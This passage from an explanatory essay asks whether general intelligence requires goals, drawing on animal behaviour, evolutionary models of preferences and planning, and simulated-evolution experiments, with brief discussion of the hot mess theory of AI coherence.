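Many animals achieve complicated results with very little flexibility. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, and inspects the inside before pulling the cricket in as food for her young. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this about forty times, and she did the same each time.

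Popular versions of the story often leave out that Fabre also found wasps in another colony that gave up the routine after two or three interruptions and took the cricket straight in. But his first wasp shows why the senses of "goal" need to be distinguished. In the behavioural sense, she has the goal of stocking her burrow, and this predicts her actions well until someone interferes. In the mechanistic sense, there is little reason to think that an expected outcome controls the inspection, since she repeats it when it has just achieved nothing. Her work also provides food for a larva that will hatch after she has sealed the burrow, but she could produce this long-term result without any long-term aim, because natural selection favoured the routine in her ancestors.

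Slime moulds solve problems without neurons. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and placed food at two points. Over several hours, it withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a thick tube along the shortest path between the food sources. A simple rule can explain this: tubes that carry more fluid grow wider, and tubes that carry less shrink. A shorter tube offers less resistance and so carries more fluid, which widens it further until the alternatives disappear.

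An observer could predict the final network by assuming that the slime mould wants a short route, so the slime mould has that goal in the behavioural sense. It probably lacks the goal in the mechanistic sense, because each tube responds only to its own flow and no part of the cell needs to represent the path or compare it with another. There is also no evidence that it has a long-term aim. The slime mould therefore shows that a physical process can solve a problem without inner goals. But it is not a counterexample to the claim that every known general intelligence has goals, because there is no sign in this example that such a process could solve many unrelated kinds of problem.

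### How consistent are human goals?

Humans are the one undisputed case of general intelligence, and their goals often conflict. The same person may save for a house and gamble, or set an early alarm and then switch it off. In the behavioural sense, each of these goals explains only part of what the person does. People do have goals in the mechanistic sense. For example, Klossek and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults who had drunk their fill of one soft drink pressed less for that drink but kept pressing for another. Some people also keep aims for decades, though many drop theirs or act against them.

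If humans count as goal-directed, the term has to include having many goals that compete and change. The human case may therefore suggest that an artificial general intelligence would want things, but not that it would pursue one fixed goal above everything else.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) went further and proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He tested the idea by asking people for their opinions. Four people listed 60 entities between them, with one person each covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person had two roles, so there were 14 participants. The coherence question asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour,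 how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. This held for living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The raters also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this difference, since extra intelligence persists only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce.

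Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged its limits. The participants all knew him and had similar backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, though he did not tell them his hypothesis. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. He also noted that people may call behaviour incoherent when they don't understand the plan behind it. For example, perhaps a crow is as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

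Readers raised further problems in an online discussion, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One pointed out that the survey found a relationship between people's ratings, which may not match the traits themselves. Others argued that the raters had probably mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree is easy to describe, but in a box with a lever that dispensed water, it would not pull the lever when it needed water. A rat's behaviour is harder to summarise, but a rat might pull the lever, which is much closer to what goal-directed means here.

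The way institutions were chosen for the list may also have produced a correlation between intelligence and coherence by itself. An institution has to be well known for someone to think of it, and it can become well known through either trait. Institutions with neither are unlikely to be listed. The less intelligent institutions on the list will therefore tend to be coherent, even if the two traits are unrelated among institutions generally.

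Even if the correlation is real, less coherent agents may still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles from 1 to 2 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness rises from 0.8 to 1. Similarly, a participant in the discussion noted that people may be much less consistent than amoebas, yet they destroy amoebas all the time with bleach and soap.

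Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the opinions with measurements, though only for AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had language models attempt each task about 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

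error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models made less consistent errors as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

A high error-incoherence score can simply mean that mistakes are rare. Suppose a model's code passes a test 90% of the time. The error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. A model that passes half the time scores 0.5, and one that always fails scores 0. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, as would a rock. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's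 authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing label, and that they had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts. The measure cannot show which systems have goals, because an agent that pursues a goal clumsily can fail differently each time, while a lookup table with a wrong entry always fails the same way.

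## When does natural selection favour goals over fixed responses?

Natural selection acts only on what an animal does, so it explains why animals behave as if they wanted food, but not why they actually want it. Inherited responses that led to food as reliably as hunger does would spread just as well.

Some animals rely on such responses. When a gust of air strikes the hair cells on a cockroach's head, the cockroach runs. *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, by the philosopher David Spurrett, takes this example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that predators cause enough of the gusts to make running worthwhile. The cockroach can escape without representing a predator or wanting to live. If selection can produce responses directly, it is puzzling that any animal has preferences.

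### A thousand rules or a few dozen values

An invented example shows one possible reason. Suppose an animal can be in 10 bodily states, such as thirsty or pregnant, and meets 20 foods in 5 habitats. A complete set of fixed responses needs a rule for every combination, or 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 rules. If one food turns poisonous, 10 × 5 = 50 rules become wrong. Mutations would have to correct them separately, and each correction would help only animals that met the food in that state and habitat.

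Another animal stores a value for each food and adjusts that value for its bodily state and the dangers of the habitat. It needs about 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 numbers and a procedure for combining them. When a food turns poisonous, lowering one number corrects all 50 responses to it. The animal could make this correction during its lifetime, after a single bout of sickness.

The saving is smaller if the values don't combine so neatly. If each food's worth depends on the animal's bodily state, as a salty root's might, the animal needs 200 values for food alone and has to change ten of them. An animal could also shorten its list of rules without using values, since one overriding rule against eating the poisonous food would cancel all 50 of the others. Values have a clearer advantage when a food becomes only slightly worse, because the animal should then still eat it when it is very hungry or has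 nothing better.

The economist Arthur Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a general version of the comparison. An animal repeatedly chooses between two of N options. It can have a rule for every pair, at a cost of d per rule, or a value for every option, at a cost of c per value plus a fixed cost C for the machinery that compares them:

cost of rules = d × N(N − 1)/2

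cost of values = C + c × N

If c and d are both 1 and C is 100, rules have the lower total for 15 options (105 against 115), and values have the lower total for 16 (116 against 120). The gap then widens quickly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N. An animal that eats only one kind of leaf would gain nothing from the machinery.

### Robson's argument from novelty

Robson's main argument in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) is about situations that an animal's ancestors never met. He considers an animal that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of different payoffs, as if between two slot machines. No inherited response can specify the better option, because which option is better varies from case to case. But an animal can also inherit a utility function, which here assigns each amount of food a number based on how many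 offspring that amount tends to produce. With it, the animal can follow a simple rule of thumb and quickly adapt to whatever the payoffs turn out to be, without any beliefs about probabilities.

Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that is optimal for every possible set of payoffs must have this same utility function implicit in it. The function need only be implicit in the animal's choices. A perfectly adaptable animal would therefore have goals in the behavioural sense, but the proof does not establish whether anything inside the animal represents the value of food.

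It may seem odd that the utility function is about food, since offspring are what count in evolution. Robson's explanation is that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose that a brood survives 60% of the time in one feeding area and 50% of the time in another. An animal that raises one brood in each, prefers the area where the brood survived and chooses at random if the results match will pick the better area only 55% of the time. Now suppose that the animal finds food on 60% of its visits to one area and 50% of its visits to the other. After 200 visits to each, it will pick the better one about 98% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

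Valuing food also lets an animal benefit from what happened to its ancestors. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe two kinds of information. Selection over many generations can establish that food is good, which one animal could hardly work out from its own few offspring. But only the living animal can find out where the food is today. A desire for food uses both, because it fixes what to look for and leaves the animal to decide how to get it.

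These models show how preferences could have been useful, but they don't show that preferences evolved for this reason. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once we take those ideas seriously.

### Why animals don't simply want descendants

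Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason for intermediate goals, which is that animals misjudge the consequences of what they do. In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and it has a utility of 1. The act of eating has its own utility, y. Let δ be the animal's estimate of its chance of success if it eats, minus its estimate if it doesn't. The animal eats when

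y + δ > 0

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an animal's chance of success is 80% if it eats and 75% if it doesn't, because there might be a famine. The animal has never seen a famine, so it estimates its chance without eating at 85%. Then δ is −0.05, and an animal that cares only about success will wrongly refuse the food. If it also enjoys eating, with y = 0.1, the total is 0.05 and it eats. It can still respond to danger. If a rival is guarding the food and the chance of success from eating falls to 60%, δ becomes −0.25, the total is −0.15, and the animal stays away.

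Samuelson and Swinkels show that caring only about reproductive success is best for an animal that processes its information flawlessly, and almost never best otherwise. They argue that selection can adjust a taste for carrots fairly easily, because animals vary in how much they like carrots and those with the most useful taste leave the most offspring. Producing a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on health is vastly harder by trial and error.

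An animal therefore needs to enjoy an action only to the extent that it underestimates its benefits. If it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't also have to enjoy courtship. So the model predicts fewer separate wants in an animal that understands more, though the wants it keeps may matter just as much.

The model also suggests that evolved wants will conflict. People can judge fairly reliably whether to hunt, because they can observe changes in hunting conditions. They judge less reliably whether to leave available food uneaten, because even a long run of good years does not rule out a famine. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can therefore be useful for the sight of uneaten food to make a person feel worse, since this encourages eating the food without also encouraging dangerous hunts. As a result, someone may be happy to leave cashews in the pantry but unable to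 resist them on the table. Such conflicts need not mean that selection has failed or that modern life has changed too fast for selection to keep up.

*How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (Van Hateren, 2015) suggests instead that organisms carry something closer to the final goal, an internal estimate of their own fitness built from cues such as danger. They vary their behaviour a lot when the estimate is low and mostly keep doing what they were doing when it is high. Van Hateren reports that this works in evolutionary simulations and regards it as the source of organisms' goal-directedness. But an organism that changes at random until things improve does not have to expect any particular outcome, so this mechanism alone would not give it goals in the mechanistic sense.

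### The philosophers' disagreement

Peter Godfrey-Smith's "environmental complexity thesis" is that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with variation in its surroundings that matters to it. Sterelny used a similar idea to explain beliefs. A reed warbler, for example, cannot always recognise a cuckoo's egg by its appearance, so it benefits from also considering whether cuckoos are nearby. He argued that belief-like states can evolve when an animal combines several sources of information and can use the result in more than one way.

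He thought desires were much less necessary. An animal's signals of hunger or thirst should be reliable because the parts of its body share the same interests, whereas other animals may send it misleading signals. A fixed ranking of drives might then be enough to decide what it does. Sea slugs seem to have such a ranking. They eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't eat the eggs and don't need to represent them as bad food.

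Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, replies that even honest signals from the body can be hard to interpret. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the cheeks have about four, so the body has to combine many unequal signals before a person can tell whether to look for warmth. A fixed ranking of needs also wastes opportunities. If any thirst outranked any hunger, an animal would abandon a large meal for a sip of water. An animal can instead compare food, water, safety and mates on a single scale of value, and Spurrett argues that selection will favour such a scale when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

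Spurrett supports this with experiments in which monkeys chose between rewards by moving their eyes. Before each movement, activity in the brain areas that control it varied with the reward the monkey could expect. This is good evidence that some brains represent value, but it doesn't show that a single scale governs everything an animal does. He expects natural preferences to be incomplete, inaccurate and distributed around the brain.

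A preference, as Spurrett uses the term, is also less than a goal in the mechanistic sense. It ranks the actions available in a situation, but it doesn't have to represent what those actions will bring about. In his paper on the priority of preferences, he points to computer programs that learn from reward without any model of the world. They store an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and correct it when the actual reward is different. A rat controlled by such a program would fail the devaluation test that real rats passed, because the stored value of pressing the lever would stay high until the rat pressed it again.

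David Papineau draws a similar distinction in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*. He describes simple animals that respond to cues, act on whichever need is strongest and learn from reward, but have no explicit information about what leads to what. Means-end reasoning requires such information and lets an animal choose an untried action because of what that action should achieve. This ability is closer to what general intelligence requires, but the argument for stored values doesn't explain it.

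In an earlier paper, *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency*, Armin Schulz criticises Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith's view that beliefs and desires evolved because they make behaviour more flexible. He thinks the main advantage is efficiency. An animal might see, smell or hear a predator and take cover in each case. If all these cues activate one representation of a predator, the animal needs only one connection from that representation to taking cover. In one of his examples, this reduces 16 behavioural dispositions to 8. Representing a goal can be efficient in a similar way, because the animal can work out a response from one general rule instead of storing every response separately. Schulz added in an essay for Aeon that such animals can adjust faster when the world changes, since they do not have to alter a vast number of reflexes.

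A review of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he never measures the resource demands he compares. A reflex-driven animal doesn't consult a list of its reflexes, so a longer list need not mean more mental work. This objection also applies to the invented example above, because 1,000 rules and 35 values are counts of entries, not amounts of energy or brain tissue. The review adds that an animal's body can sometimes make a representation unnecessary. A female cricket can find a singing male without representing where he is, because the placement of her hearing organs steers her towards the sound.

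Schulz and his opponents may both be partly right, since a compact arrangement is often easier to change. But their predictions differ for a stable environment with very many situations. Flexibility would have little value there, while efficiency could still favour representations even if the animal never needed to do anything new.

### When does planning beat habit?

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to test which surroundings make planning worthwhile. The prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. The predator was about 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It chased the prey with a probability of 75% and otherwise moved at random.

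Some of the prey planned each move by simulating up to 5,000 future states, including the predator's likely responses, and then favouring the moves that seemed best. Others followed habits. They chose from a collection of complete routes on which the best planners had survived, preferring routes that had worked before, and kept to their choice whatever the predator did.

In an open grid, which represented clear water, habits worked as well as planning. The safest route simply followed the edge. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, with 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. They measured clutter by entropy, where a higher number here means more obstacles:

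| Clutter (entropy) | Planning compared with habit | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0 to 0.3) | No significant difference | Much the same each time |
| Medium (0.4 to 0.6) | Planning gave significantly better survival | Varied with the predator's movements |
| High (0.7 to 0.9) | No significant difference | Much the same each time |

With medium clutter, the planners hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from their route. They also had to see far enough for planning to help. When Mugan and MacIver limited the planners' vision to between one and five squares, the planners did no better than habit-following prey with long-range vision. *How Sensory Ecology Affects the Utility of Planning*, a conference paper on the same question, also reports that extra planning made almost no difference to prey with short-range vision.

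The medium layouts, with their patches of open ground and cover, resembled savannas more than open water or coral reefs. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more useful after vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see much further. This is plausible, but the simulations did not include evolution. They compared prey survival under two methods the researchers had designed, and both kinds of prey started with the same destination.

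The setup also favoured planning. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, which few real animals could have. The habits were fixed routes rather than rules that responded to what the prey saw. A rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" might have done well without planning. The results show that planning can beat a memorised sequence, but not that it would beat every set of fixed responses.

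### The cost of having goals

Planning takes time, and an animal that stops to compare escape routes may be killed before it finishes. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves, but about 268 million sequences of fourteen. Mugan and MacIver's planners could examine only about six moves ahead and had to estimate the rest. Choosing a move by habit takes the same time however long the route is. Schulz also acknowledges in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that decisions based on representations tend to be slower than reflexes.

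Building and running a brain that can plan also has major disadvantages. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the energy human brains use, the danger babies' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth, and the long development afterwards.

Even simple preferences cost something, because telling similar values apart requires precision. Robson imagines an animal that can detect only whether an option is above or below some threshold. If two options fall on the same side, it chooses at random. The best threshold is the median of the options it meets, and the animal then makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. With N thresholds, spaced so that options fall equally often into each interval, the result is

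probability of error = 1 / (2(N + 1))

Nine thresholds reduce the error to 5%, but reducing it to 0.5% takes 99. If greater precision requires more resources, at some point the gain from better preferences will be too small to justify them. The best thresholds also depend on what is available, so an animal should judge food against what it has recently found rather than on an absolute scale.

Simple rules may do almost as well as the best possible strategy. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to learn which source was better, and came within 5% of the best possible result. Calculating the best strategy would have been extremely complicated. But a rule of thumb like this still depends on something counting as success, so it is an alternative to elaborate planning more than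 to preferences.

An animal can plan in some situations and rely on habit in others. Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas, where many routes were open, and relied on habit elsewhere. These prey survived about as often as prey that always planned. Real rats may do something similar. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, the brain activity that represents its location can move ahead of it along the possible paths.

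### What the theory predicts

Fixed responses should evolve when the same action stays right for many generations and a simple cue shows when to perform it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection can just reward the right action if the chances of success never change. Responses should also stay fixed when speed matters more than accuracy, or when a body part has only one use and nothing competes for it. Spurrett's example is a car's airbag, which can inflate without comparing options.

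Stored values become more useful as an animal meets more situations and has more needs competing for the same muscles. Whether it inherits or learns a value should depend on how quickly the world changes. If a food's effects vary from place to place, the animal should learn the food's value. An inherited desire or fear will work better for a danger, such as famine, that doesn't change but is too rare or deadly to learn about from experience.

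For natural selection to favour planning towards goals, the best action must also depend on circumstances that memorised responses don't cover, and the animal must be able to predict consequences accurately enough and early enough to act on them. If it cannot predict far ahead, or if every action leads to much the same result, planning will bring too little benefit to justify the resources it uses.

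The same conditions should apply to evolution inside a computer. If food always appears in the same place in a simulated world, selection won't favour anything beyond a fixed sequence of moves. Selection would favour goals more strongly in a world where programs keep meeting unfamiliar problems, provided that they have to act to solve them and can foresee some of the results. Such a world is also the most likely to favour general intelligence. But the theory doesn't imply that the programs would want to survive or reproduce, because even in animals selection usually favours wanting other things that lead to those outcomes.

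## What have simulated-evolution experiments produced?

Researchers have evolved simple creatures in computer simulations since at least the early 1990s, so we can compare the theory with what selection has produced. The results depend partly on what the researchers built in. In some experiments, they gave the creatures needs, and evolution determined how the creatures acted on them. In others, evolution also determined what the creatures found rewarding.

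### Agents with built-in needs

*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, 2001) simulated a row of 900 cells where patches of grass grew for a while and then disappeared. The agents could rest, step left or right, jump, eat, or try to mate with either neighbour. Each could detect only its own cell and the two beside it. If two neighbours tried to mate with each other at the same time, they produced a child whose neural network was a slightly altered mixture of theirs. Agents died when their energy ran out, and variants spread by having children, without anyone scoring the agents.

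Each agent's network also received two numbers that the researchers called motivations. With R for the agent's energy, they were

motivation to find food = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

motivation to mate = min(R/R₁, 1)

Here R₀ is the energy level the researchers treated as optimal, and R₁, the best level for reproducing, is half of R₀. An agent with 20% of the optimal energy has a food motivation of 0.8 and a mating motivation of 0.4. At 60%, its food motivation is 0.4 and its mating motivation is at its maximum of 1.

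The first 200 agents all had the same instincts. They ate grass or moved towards it, tried to mate with any neighbour, and jumped away if they had neighbours on both sides. The motivations had no effect at first, because their connections to the actions had a strength of zero. Mutations could then strengthen any of these connections or make them negative.

In the evolved agents, the motivations controlled the instincts. An agent with little energy suppressed mating and looked for food, while an agent with plenty mainly tried to mate. Burtsev and his co-authors describe this as a two-level hierarchy in which motivations determine which simple reflexes operate.

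For comparison, they evolved other populations with the motivation inputs switched off. When grass had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in a cell at each step, both kinds of population starved. At 1 in 200, only the population with motivations survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, but the one with motivations grew larger.

The researchers built in much of the goal structure: the two needs, the formulas that turned energy into motivation, and the instincts that the motivations came to control. The connections between them evolved, which is a real result, since the researchers hadn't programmed hungry agents to stop mating. However, the motivation inputs were also the agents' only information about their own energy. An attempt to mate used 20 times as much energy as resting, even if it failed, so an agent that couldn't tell when it was running low would waste a lot. The populations with motivations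 may have done better simply because their agents could detect when their energy was low.

These agents have the goals of feeding and reproducing in the behavioural sense, but they probably have no goals in the mechanistic sense. Their network has a single layer of seven neurons, one for each action, which connects the present inputs directly to the actions. Nothing in it represents what eating will achieve, and a hungry agent would keep eating the grass if it became poisonous. The network also has no memory for storing a long-term aim.

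Selection can also weaken a drive that researchers build in. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes evolved controllers for e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots. Hunger initially encouraged exploration, with a strength set by hand at 0.6. After evolution, the strength was 0.48 in one run, 0.13 in another and −0.19 in a third, where hunger discouraged exploration. The reflex to avoid obstacles also weakened in every run. Three runs are too few to show a general pattern, but they suggest that evolution may not preserve the drives a designer starts with.

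### Two animats with the same score

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, used very small artificial organisms, called animats, to ask what it takes for a system to have goals. Each animat lived in a grid of 16 by 36 cells whose left and right edges joined. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat could move one cell sideways at each step. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness was the number of blocks it handled correctly.

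An animat's brain had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them. Each element was either on or off. The brain began with no connections, and mutations added them and changed the logical rules by which the elements responded. A sensor registered only whether a block was above it. A single reading didn't show which way the block was drifting, so the animat needed some memory of earlier readings.

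Albantakis reports on 50 separate populations that evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen of them produced animats that played perfectly, with a variety of strategies and wiring. She compares two of these animats. In the first, signals travel only from the sensors towards the motors. In the second, two hidden elements also send signals to each other, so the state of each depends partly on the other's state a moment earlier.

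In the behavioural sense, both animats have the goal of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Albantakis calls this description extrinsic because it reflects the experimenter's selection rule. She then looks for something inside the animats that might make the goal their own.

One possibility is that the brain represents the world. She discusses a measure of the information that a brain holds about its surroundings beyond what its sensors are currently detecting:

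R = H(E : M | S)

E stands for features of the environment, such as a block's size and direction, M for the brain's internal state, and S for the state of its sensors. H is the information that E and M share when S is known. If the sensors are blank but a hidden element shows which of two equally likely directions the block was moving in, R is one bit. An ordinary camera scores zero however sharp its picture is, because everything in the picture comes from the current sensor reading.

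In a similar game, larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits. They seem to have needed very little information about the world beyond their current sensor readings. Albantakis adds that even a high value would not prove much, because information that a scientist can read from a brain might not affect what the brain does.

She therefore turns to how the elements affect one another. If an element switches on only when both of its inputs were on, then its being on rules out three of the four states those inputs could have been in. Its state also limits what other elements can do next. Integrated information theory combines such constraints into a quantity called Φ, which is roughly the information lost when we divide a system in the least damaging way. The first animat has a Φ of zero because its brain has parts that the rest never affects. In the second, the two linked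 elements have a Φ above zero.

Albantakis concludes that the second animat contains a small unified entity with some independence from its surroundings, while the first is only a cascade of switches. In her view, a goal can be meaningful to a system only if the system is unified in this way, so the first animat has no goals of its own, despite its perfect score. She does not claim that the second has any either, because its two linked elements provide at most three mechanisms and she thinks intrinsic goals require an enormous number.

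The comparison is good evidence that we can't infer a system's internal organisation from its success. Albantakis's criterion for goals is more doubtful, partly because integrated information theory is a contested theory of consciousness. Two switches that only copy each other are also integrated, and nobody would say that they pursue an outcome. Choosing actions for their outcomes also doesn't seem to require integration. Albantakis accepts that a purely feedforward network could in theory solve any task if it had enough elements. Such a network could work out the results of several moves and select the best. It would then have a goal in the mechanistic sense, even though its Φ would be zero. Her criterion is better suited to judging whether a goal matters to the system than whether it guides the system's behaviour.

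By the mechanistic standard, neither animat is a good candidate for having goals. Each has at most four hidden elements, which leaves little room to represent a catch that hasn't happened yet, let alone compare it with a miss. Neither could have an aim that extends beyond the falling blocks.

Six of the thirteen perfect populations had feedback connections, so feedback gave no obvious advantage. But the animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder game, which required more memory because they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis explains that integrated brains do the same work with fewer elements and are more flexible. This fits the theory that complex environments favour more complex internal mechanisms, although these need not include goals.

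### Evolving what a learner finds rewarding

An animat inherits its behaviour, but a creature could instead inherit a sense of what is good and learn during its lifetime how to get it. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Their organisms inherited a network that evaluated their situation, and used its evaluations to learn how to act. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

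The inherited evaluations don't have to match fitness. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that a motivation system must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates, because the best thing for a creature to want depends on what it can do. For example, a fear of deep water might save an animal that cannot swim but starve one that fishes.

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large the gap between reward and fitness can be. They defined the best reward function, r\*, as

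r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over the environments it might be born into. The agent tries to get as much reward as possible, while the search keeps the reward that leads to the most fitness. One candidate rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. The best reward does at least as well as this one and might do much better.

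In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looked for worms in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could detect it only by going there. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learned a model of its world and used the model to plan before every move.

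| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird that received a reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped exploring. The best reward was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

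where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, since c is 1. If c is 2, the second term is already 0.49, more than three times the reward for eating. Measured by its rewards, this bird is mainly an explorer that also likes worms, and it eats about one every 24 steps.

The other experiment produced something like play. Agents lived in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, however, no food was available for the first 10,000 steps of life and plenty was available for the next 10,000. The best reward made hunger less unpleasant while the agent was opening a box. Agents with this reward ran between the boxes and opened them during the first half of their lives, so they already knew where to go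 when food arrived. With the best reward based only on eating, an agent mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

"Evolution" is a loose description of these searches. In the boxes experiment, Singh's team tried about 54,000 reward functions, with no population or inheritance. They also chose the terms those functions could include. They included a novelty term because they expected exploration to help, and the search found how much weight to give it. Later researchers did evolve populations of reward functions. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), the reward comes from small programs that mutate and reproduce, a method called genetic programming.

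Singh and his co-authors attribute the gap to the learner's limitations. An agent with a long enough life, complete information and a suitable learning method could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. They cite Samuelson and Swinkels, whose theory also implies that a more capable learner needs fewer substitutes for fitness. But a general intelligence would still have a limited life and incomplete information, so we should not expect the gap to disappear.

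The worm-hunting bird is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense, because it chooses each move based on the reward its model predicts. It has long-term aims only to a limited extent. Its preferences stay the same throughout its life, but it discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

### Prey that liked predators

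In Singh's experiments, the researchers chose a measure of fitness and searched for a reward that raised it. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, instead let rewards evolve through birth and death. Their world held up to 450 prey, which ate pellets of food, and up to 50 predators, which ate the prey. Each animal inherited four weights that determined its reward:

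reward = w_eat × (amount eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest predator)

If the weight w_pred is negative, being near a predator is unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya treat as fear. The weights started close to zero and changed by mutation. Newborn animals inherited these weights but not their parents' skills. Each began with a random neural network and learned, through reinforcement learning, to earn the rewards the weights defined.

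Kanagawa and Doya ran the default world five times, with roughly 500 generations of prey in each run. Eating became rewarding for both species every time. Prey often evolved a fear of predators, but in two of the five runs most prey evolved an attraction to them. These prey were also strongly attracted to one another, and the researchers suggest that living in groups may have made individual fear unnecessary.

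In another run, both arrangements existed at once after the prey population split into two family lines at about 5 million steps. One line formed larger groups, and most of its members were attracted to predators. Members of the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. This second line became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps.

Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths and could catch them more easily. In a separate world without predators, agents lost 10 units of energy whenever they hit a stationary pit but did not evolve a fear of pits, so animals don't necessarily come to fear everything that harms them.

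These results matter for undesigned intelligence because the default runs had the same rules and differed only by chance. Someone who knew exactly what selection favoured could have predicted that prey would want food, but not whether they would want to be near predators. However, the researchers had included only four possible wants.

Rewards may also become less important as evolution continues. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward is a stepping stone. It lets a population discover useful behaviour reliably but slowly, because a reward contains little information. A mutation might let other information affect learning too, and selection will keep it if it helps. After many such changes, the animals would depend much less on explicit rewards from their environment. If this is right, some goals could be a temporary stage in the evolution of an ability.

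### Large ecologies with no set objective

The largest of these experiments comes from the Kempner Institute at Harvard University. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes simulated worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent had its own neural network, which did not change during the agent's life. Agents change only through mutation because there is no learning signal, as project leader Aaron Walsman explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

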